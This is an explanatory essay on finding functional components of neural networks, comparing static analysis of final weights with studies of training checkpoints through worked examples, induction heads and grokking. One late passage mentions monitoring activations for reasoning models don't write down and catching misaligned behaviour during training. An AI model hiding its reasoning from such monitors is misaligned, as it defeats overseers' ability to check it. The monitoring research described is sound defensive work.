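# Using training dynamics rather than final weights to identify functional components of neural networks

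## What a functional component is and what training records about it

A functional component of a neural network is a set of parameters, neurons or attention heads that together carry out an identifiable part of the network's computation. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't design these components, which develop during training. A researcher who wants to find them can therefore study either the finished network or the training that produced it.

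Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal mechanisms, has mostly studied finished networks. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also describe a newer direction, developmental interpretability, which draws inferences about a network's computations from how it learned. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this newer direction on scientific grounds. They regard a model as a snapshot of a process, and an account of that process can apply to every model it produces, not just to one set of weights.

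### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output through a chain of simple operations. The intermediate results are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Training usually starts from random parameters and reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's error. Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes their loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises most steeply. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

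new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero, which turns the rule into a differential equation known as gradient flow. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the full sequence of parameter values from initialization to the final checkpoint is the training path. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress how open this process is to measurement: a researcher can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. In their view the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since the quantities interact in nonlinear ways and in very many dimensions.

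Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token it computes how much weight to give to other tokens, and it adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's own vector. An MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as

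h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream on entry and h″ the stream on exit, with normalisation steps left out. The vector at the top of the stack is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have contributed, and a researcher can take out one contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

### What makes a set of parameters a component

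*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains why heads, neurons and layers make poor functional components, even though the architecture already separates them. Single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. The paper describes reverse engineering a network as splitting it into simpler parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. When a test fails, the proposed role or the split itself may be wrong.

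A component can therefore span several of the architecture's divisions and include only some of the individual weights in each. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks for components at the level of individual weights. Its method freezes the trained weights and trains an on/off switch for each one on a target task, such as a subset of the original problem. The weights that stay on form the subnetwork responsible for that task. To check that the subnetwork serves task A and not task B, the researcher trains the switches on A and tests the resulting subnetwork on both.

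The usual test of a proposed component is ablation: remove or replace the component's output and measure how far the prediction depends on it. If S is the component, x an input and M a measure of performance, the effect is

M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced).

The replacement can be zero, an average activation, or the activation from a different input, and the choice can change the result. Barez and colleagues distinguish three properties that such experiments can establish. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component operates normally, and specific if other behaviours are unaffected. Circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers identify through these experiments, rarely have all three properties in full. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to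 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, partly because networks contain redundant pathways. A weak ablation effect may therefore mean that a component has no role, or that another component compensates for its removal.

### Three kinds of training evidence

Research on "training dynamics" draws on evidence of quite different sorts, which differ in what a researcher must have on disk.

*Path evidence* comes from many checkpoints of one run. It shows when a part took shape, which parts changed together, and whether a change inside the network came before or after a change in its behaviour. One small example comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. Trott and a co-author measured how strongly each attention head attended from an ambiguous word ("lamb") to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated"). In one layer of the smallest model, two of the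 four heads began to do this at about the time the model began to separate the meanings. This timing alone does not show that the heads contribute to the ability, so the researchers ablated candidate heads at every checkpoint. Early in training, the ablations made no difference, as expected before the ability existed. Later, they partly impaired it. Larger models had more redundancy among their heads.

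*Local evidence* comes from the shape of the loss around a single setting of the parameters, described by its slope (the gradient) and its curvature (how fast the slope changes in each direction). A researcher can measure it with the parameters, a loss and some data, without earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues discuss the local learning coefficient, an effective count of the parameter directions that the data constrain, in their chapter on learning dynamics, but it is defined at one point in parameter space. It provides path evidence only when measured at multiple checkpoints.

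*Data evidence* concerns how particular training examples affected the network. Biderman and colleagues point out that methods based on hypothetically reshuffling the data and retraining answer a different question from methods that measure each example's effect in the actual run, because examples that come late in training have a larger influence. Neither question requires saved checkpoints. A researcher can estimate an example's influence from gradients and curvature at the final parameters, or can retrain on altered data, which takes computing time. Some methods do use checkpoints. TracIn, for instance, takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient at each of several checkpoints and adds up the results, so it combines data evidence with path evidence.

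Only path evidence requires a history.

### A model with four weights

A model small enough to solve by hand makes the differences concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four weights:

f = ab·x₁ + cd·x₂

The training data contain two types of example. Type A has inputs (1, 0) and makes up 90% of the data; type B has inputs (0, 1) and makes up the other 10%. The target is 1 for both. The loss is half the average squared error, and all four weights start at 0.1. The model is a diagonal linear network, which *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses to study learning in stages. Each input passes through two weights in a row, just as a signal in a larger network passes through successive layers.

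Because no example has both inputs switched on, the loss splits into two independent parts:

L = ½ [0.9(1 − ab)² + 0.1(1 − cd)²]

Under gradient flow the first pair obeys

da/dt = 0.9·b(1 − ab) and db/dt = 0.9·a(1 − ab).

The rate at which a grows is proportional to b, and the reverse. While both are small, both grow slowly; as either grows, it speeds up the other. Nam and colleagues call this dynamical feedback. The difference a² − b² never changes during training, so two weights that start equal stay equal. Write u for the product ab and p for the frequency of the example type. Then a² = b² = u, and the two equations combine into one:

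du/dt = 2pu(1 − u), with solution u(t) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−2pt)).

The product reaches one half when t = ln 99 / (2p), which is 2.55 for ab and 22.98 for cd. The 99 comes from the starting product, 0.01.

| Time | ab | cd | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 2.55 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| 22.98 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.013 |
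| 40 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 |

The checkpoints reveal the components. The weights a and b rise together, as do c and d, and the second pair has barely moved when the first has finished forming. The total loss shows this less clearly. About nine tenths of its decrease happens by t = 5, and the entire formation of the second pair appears as a slow decline from 0.047. On type B examples alone, the loss falls from nearly one half to zero as the second pair forms.

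Multiplying two weights together causes the wait. If single weights that start at zero replace ab and cd, the half-way times become 0.77 and 6.93. These still differ ninefold, but both weights begin to climb immediately. When the first reaches 90 per cent of its final value, the second is at 23 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the four-weight model. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) reports a similar contrast between deep linear networks, which learn strong patterns before weak ones in stage-like steps, and shallow networks, which learn essentially all of them at the same time.

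The equation comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They rescaled the inputs so that all directions had equal variance. With this rescaling, the strength of a pattern in the data determines both how fast the network learns it and the final value of its product. In the four-weight model, frequency affects only the speed, and both products end at 1. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on the same task and found similar learning curves, though they cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

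*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, in which an ordinary two-layer network was trained on five tasks of unequal frequency. Each task asked for the parity of three particular bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even), and the network had to discover which three of 32 bits mattered. The paper's solvable model had one pair of weights per task and the answer to each task built in, so it learned faster than the network. A single constant, fitted on a network that learned one task alone, corrected for this by slowing the model by a factor of 22. With that constant fixed, the model predicted when each of the five abilities would appear in the two-layer network, and the paper reports an equivalent result for a transformer. Products of weights and unequal frequencies can thus account for staged learning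 in some nonlinear networks, at least where the tasks are as cleanly separate as these.

Ablating the trained four-weight model identifies the pairs without any training history. Setting either a or b to zero drops the output on type A examples from 1 to 0 and leaves the output on type B examples unchanged. Setting either c or d to zero drops the output on type B examples and leaves type A unchanged. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. The sufficiency test then shows that the component is the pair and not the single weight, because the output on type A examples is 0 when only a is kept and 1 when both a and b are kept.

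The final weights don't show the order in which the pairs formed, because all four equal 1. If training had stopped at t = 30, cd would have been at 0.80 and an analyst might have guessed that it formed later, but convergence removes that clue. Someone who also has the training data can make a slightly better guess. Removing the first pair raises the average loss by 0.45, while removing the second raises it by only 0.05, and the curvature of the loss differs between the pairs in the same nine-to-one ratio. Both differences reflect how common each type of example is, and the pair for the more common type usually forms first. But if a and b start at 0.001 and c and d at 0.5, with the same data, cd passes one half at t = 5.49, before ab does at t = 7.68. That run ends with the same weights, ablation results and curvature as the original, so an analyst would need a record of the run to know which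 pair formed first.

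## The case for analysing only the finished network

An analyst who only wants to know how the four-weight model works does not need that record. Both runs ended with the same weights, so the two finished models behave identically. In a network of any size, the architecture and final weights determine what the network does with each input, apart from the random numbers that a language model uses when it samples words.

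Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, likens a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the program's memory. On this analogy, earlier checkpoints are old versions of the program. They may give a reverse engineer useful hints, but the processor never runs them.

Interventions on the finished network also test causes directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the field's explanations to be causal and falsifiable. The claim that a certain head copies names meets this standard, because researchers can use it to predict what will go wrong when they remove the head. They can't predict this from when the head formed, which is why Trott had to ablate the heads whose timing matched the new ability.

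A component's history can mislead researchers about what it does now. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who labelled this neuron from an early checkpoint would have misjudged its later role. But the same history explains why one neuron responds to such different strings, which is hard to guess from the final weights.

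Having all the weights doesn't settle where one component ends and another begins. The main static methods draw those boundaries in quite different ways.

### Circuits from ablation and patching

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a competent language model gives "are" a higher score than "is". The researcher takes the difference between the two scores as the measure M, and then:

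1. runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", where "is" should win, and saves the activations;
2. runs it on the plural sentence, but replaces one component's output with the saved output from the singular sentence;
3. records how far M moves towards its singular value;
4. repeats this for other components, and for the connections between them, and keeps those with large effects;
5. replaces everything outside the resulting circuit and checks that the behaviour survives.

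This technique is called activation patching. It changes little besides the one fact that differs between the sentences, so the rest of the network receives fairly normal inputs, unlike when an output is set to zero.

Large models have more than a million neurons, too many to patch singly. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ (singular activation − plural activation) × ∂M/∂(activation)

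One backward pass at the final weights gives the gradients with respect to every neuron's activation. These are different from the gradients used to update the weights during training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for MLP neurons that uses activation gradients, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement.

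A circuit is a causal account of one behaviour that researchers choose in advance. It doesn't divide the whole network into parts, and a circuit for another task may use some of the same neurons for something else. Researchers who wanted a general inventory of the network's parts turned to other methods.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023) explained that neurons seemed unsuitable for such an inventory because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions in its activations.

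A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, f lists the strengths of the features, and each column of W_d is one feature's direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. A common training loss is

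|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Minimising the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty λ keeps most features at zero on any given input. To interpret a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The researcher can then test whether the feature affects the model's output by subtracting its contribution from x and running the rest of the model. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates a computation rather than just a state.

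Readable features don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the network learned. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the usual aggregate scores often failed to distinguish them from autoencoders trained on real models. This may be because text has a sparse structure that random networks largely preserve, or because random networks create or amplify such structure. Some features of trained models did clearly come from learned computation, so the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the method. A random network is a useful control. Ablation is a harder test than readability because a random network has no abilities to lose.

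The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but with different random seeds, learned different features. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They described the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. Such features are enough for many purposes, such as detecting a topic, but not for counting a network's components, since the count would partly depend on the autoencoder's seed. Agreement with a method that works on different principles, such as clustering by susceptibility (how much a component's measurements change when the data shift slightly), would be better evidence that a feature is a real component than a readable label would be.

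### Clusters of strongly connected neurons

Another approach ignores activations altogether. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated an MLP as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. They looked for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. Their measure of a division into groups X₁, …, X_k is the normalised cut:

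n-cut = Σ (link strength leaving Xᵢ) / (total link strength of the neurons in Xᵢ)

A lower n-cut means a better division. The best division of the four-weight model into two groups puts each input with the hidden neuron it feeds, and the shared output in either group. One link of strength 1 crosses the boundary, and the groups' totals are 3 and 5, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/5 = 0.53. Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally hard. Filan and colleagues therefore approximated it with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, and they set the number of groups to 12.

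Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters, so the researchers compared each network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. MLPs trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Smaller image networks gave mixed results, and pruning weak weights did not reliably increase clusterability.

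One experiment indirectly links the clusters to function. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version both digits belonged to the same class, and in the other they were chosen at random and the network had to add them. Processing the two halves separately helps with addition, and the networks that learned to add were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than those that saw matching digits.

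However, link strengths can't show what a cluster does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead grouped neurons by behaviour, using two kinds of similarity measure. "Upstream" measures compare what drives the neurons, by checking whether their activations vary together across inputs or whether they are sensitive to the same changes in an input. "Downstream" measures compare what the neurons affect, by checking whether they move the outputs in similar ways or whether changing one alters how much the loss depends on the other. This last measure uses second derivatives with respect to activations, not parameters, and needs only the finished network, some data and the loss.

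In small fully connected networks, upstream measures mostly agreed with one another on the clusters, as did downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed very little with each other. For example, two neurons may both respond to cat faces, but one raises the score for "animal" and the other lowers the score for "vehicle". Whether they belong together depends on whether "the same function" means the same cause or the same effect, and someone analysing only the finished network has to decide that before clustering.

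### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for components in the weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) writes the network's full list of parameters as a sum of components, each of which can span several layers. For each batch of inputs, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output and runs the network with only the few that contribute most. APD trains the components until they sum to the original weights, the selected few reproduce the original output, and each is as simple as possible. In the four-weight model, one component would ideally contain a and b, with zeros elsewhere, and another would contain c and d.

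Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) is cheaper and works on one weight matrix at a time. It writes the matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A small auxiliary network gives every piece an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for input x. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c(x) and 1, and requires the output to stay close to the original. This leaves a piece with importance 1 fully on, but a piece with importance 0 can be scaled by any amount from 0 to 1 without changing the output much. A penalty keeps the total importance low.

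Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text by letting the importance of a piece depend on other tokens in the sequence. They first tried it on a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, trained on an induction task. A special token appeared twice, and the model had to predict the token that had followed its first appearance. In the expected solution, the first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it.

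SPD recovered this circuit. It used one piece for each matrix that controls where the heads attend, and one for the matrix that determines what information the first head moves. The corresponding matrix in the second head needed 11 pieces, with about five active at a time, probably because it had to transmit which of 128 tokens to copy. But the decomposed first layer had noticeably different attention patterns from the original, although the final predictions were almost the same.

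Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2-small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The resulting decomposition had 96 active pieces. Three pieces in the first MLP responded only to the athletes' names, and suppressing them in the original model sharply lowered the probability of the right sport while leaving unrelated examples largely unaffected. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered Tiger Woods. With so few examples, however, unused pieces can take on computations that the original model never performed. To discourage this, they added a loss computed with only some of the layers replaced by their decomposed versions at a time. Most of their evidence for faithfulness still comes from ablations, and nobody knows the true components of GPT-2-small. Local loss landscape decomposition,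 a related method, reconstructs per-example gradients instead of the weights.

Even with perfect optimisation, SPD's answer may not be unique. SPD treats the first layer of the four-weight model as a 2 × 2 matrix with a and c, both equal to 1, on the diagonal. It could split this matrix into a piece that contains only a and a piece that contains only c, and each type of example would need one of them. It could also split it into a piece with ½ in all four positions and a remainder. The piece with ½ everywhere turns either input, (1, 0) or (0, 1), into (½, ½), which the second layer adds up to the correct output, 1. The remainder never affects the output. Both splits sum to the original matrix and use one first-layer piece per example, so SPD's objective does not favour the split that matches the pairs.

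### Weights that are not function

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show that a weight's size doesn't reliably indicate whether it matters, even in a one-layer transformer, which makes it harder to read a circuit directly from the weights. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder and multiplied matrices to obtain "virtual weights", the direct effect of every token, position or feature on every other unit. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. All of these connections pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so unrelated units can be strongly connected.

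In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the predictions:

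effectiveness = ½ × average over inputs of Var_p(a)

where a is the list of the weight's contributions to the scores of possible next tokens, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities p. A weight that only raises tokens the model considers hopeless scores close to zero. Its helpfulness is the rise in average loss when a researcher removes it. Both measures need data, and helpfulness needs a great deal of it, but neither needs an earlier checkpoint.

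Sorting by effectiveness pushed "utions" far down the list and brought "E" up to second place. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01. So static analysis can deal with much of the interference, but it still leaves too many weights to read. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a tiny model. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the helpfulness. They suspect that better units would do more than better filters to make the network readable.

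An alternative is to train networks whose weights are mostly zero from the start. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that circuits in such networks could be small and interpretable but unfaithful to what the model computes.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition but now thinks researchers misread it. In Cammarata's view, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

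Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7 per cent have two related ones. These figures come from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text.

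inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The result doesn't show that the neurons are hard to interpret one by one. It does show that a complete account of even one prediction involves more of them as models grow.

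In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated jobs, but its output is the same in both. Lange and colleagues found the same gap between upstream and downstream similarity, but here it occurs within a single neuron. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

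They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. So even when neurons are readable, finding components still requires working out which neurons act together. Readable neurons can be useful before that work is done. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

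The broader claim is still disputed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet lacks the later architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons legible, so this is weak evidence about current models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports sharper objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

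Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly useful for safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Much of that work still involves analysing finished models, for instance by monitoring their activations for reasoning that they don't write down. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it arises in training and to help predict how training will shape later models, and the final weights are available too late for those purposes.

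## The case for following mechanisms through saved checkpoints

Naomi Saphra, a language model researcher, thinks that studying only the finished network leaves out part of the explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra observes that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, and proposes asking why it works that way. Evolutionary biologists explain an animal's anatomy by its ancestry, and Saphra thinks a network's structure likewise makes sense only in light of the gradient descent that produced it.

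Neural networks may have vestigial parts, as animals do. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Classifiers got better when researchers stopped these neurons from developing, even though the neurons seem like something a classifier would need. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explains them as a remnant of early training.

Saphra also doubts that ablating part of a finished network settles what that part does. Switching off a neuron might ruin a model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts. If a structure really is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training, so researchers can also check whether they do. The classifier example supports a slightly different point, because it was an intervention during training that showed the selective neurons were unnecessary. Checkpoints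 alone would have shown only that they formed early.

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress toward a science of training by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a model's properties before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired properties. Developers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, but predictions of anything more specific are much weaker. In one study of memorisation, partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages the final model would memorise, but still not reliable enough to depend on.

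Checkpoints are also useful for a more practical reason, because an analyst may find facts about a network's parts in them that they would miss by studying only the final weights.

### How a checkpoint study works

A checkpoint study typically follows the same steps as Trott's work on ambiguous words. Researchers measure the mechanism in every candidate component at every checkpoint, compare when the mechanism and the related ability develop, and ablate the component at several checkpoints.

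The results depend heavily on the measure, which also has to work on a half-trained network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually work out the completed mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Because this approach starts from the final weights, it can date the parts that survived but will miss any that formed and later disappeared. Researchers can instead define the measure by behaviour, so that any component can qualify at any point in training, or learn it from many checkpoints at once.

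### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known checkpoint study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), defined induction heads by their behaviour. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, the head responds to the next "Mrs" by raising the score of "Dursley". The study tested whether such heads account for in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers trained 34 transformers, one run each, and saved checkpoints during training.

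To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. They scored each head by how much it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Random sequences rule out familiar phrases that the model could have memorised. They measured the ability separately, on ordinary text:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

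A model that uses context well has a much lower loss late in a passage than early in it. Loss is measured in nats, the unit that results from taking natural logarithms of probabilities. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. The training loss also dipped visibly, even though it averages over all predictions. After the change, the models were better at predicting repeats of "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" again. One-layer models didn't go through this change and never formed induction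 heads.

The timing fits the hypothesis, but something else could have produced both changes. An induction head relies on an earlier head to mark what came before each token, as in the two-layer model that Christensen and Smith decomposed. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine layers, which made induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing vectors called keys. In the altered models, the key at position j became a mixture of its own key and the previous one:

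new key = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where each head learned its own value of s between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers moved one change and the other moved with it.

Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the sudden change to the end of training. The results were less conclusive for models with MLPs, because MLPs and heads can interact. They did not ablate heads in their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence for those models is correlational.

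A steady score after the change doesn't prove the mechanism behind it stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues describe later studies in which in-context learning proved temporary, or models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorised it in their weights. Induction heads may therefore be a better explanation of how in-context learning begins than of how a fully trained model does it.

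### A circuit that forms before the ability appears

The timing looks different in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

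The researchers first reverse engineered the finished network. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. To choose an answer to a + b, it gives each candidate c a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For any other c the five waves are out of step and partly cancel. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing all the others lowered it by 70 per cent.

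Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the addition circuit improves. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit instead.

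| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | falls sharply | keeps falling | levels off |

The network first memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 epochs it gradually built the addition circuit, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Dating the circuit by the jump would have placed it thousands of epochs too late. The test Saphra suggests, which requires structure and function to appear strictly together, would also have failed here, because leftover memorisation hid the function.

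Nobody could have used these measures to follow the original run live, because the five frequencies came from the end of it. Nanda and colleagues also say that the measures can't predict when the jump will happen. But the history did lead to later work, described by Barez and colleagues, that explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that weight decay favours. That explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising when it trains further on too little data. Biderman and colleagues hope for this kind of success, though so far it has come in very small networks.

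### Matching features across checkpoints

Large language models don't come with one neat algorithm whose progress a researcher can track. Sparse autoencoders could supply features to track instead, but training a separate one on each checkpoint would produce separate lists, with no simple way to match their entries. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list for several checkpoints. For each token, it takes the activation vectors x_c from all the checkpoints c and computes

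f = ReLU(Σ_c Wₑᶜ x_c + b) and x̂_c = W_dᶜ f + bᶜ

The feature strengths f are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own feature directions, the columns of W_dᶜ. The training loss penalises long directions, so a feature's direction shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where it doesn't help to reconstruct the activations. The direction's length across checkpoints therefore shows roughly when the feature exists.

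In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random initial weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and the majority then lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Before about step 1,000, the models were mainly learning how often words and pairs of words occur, which accounts for much of the early fall in loss.

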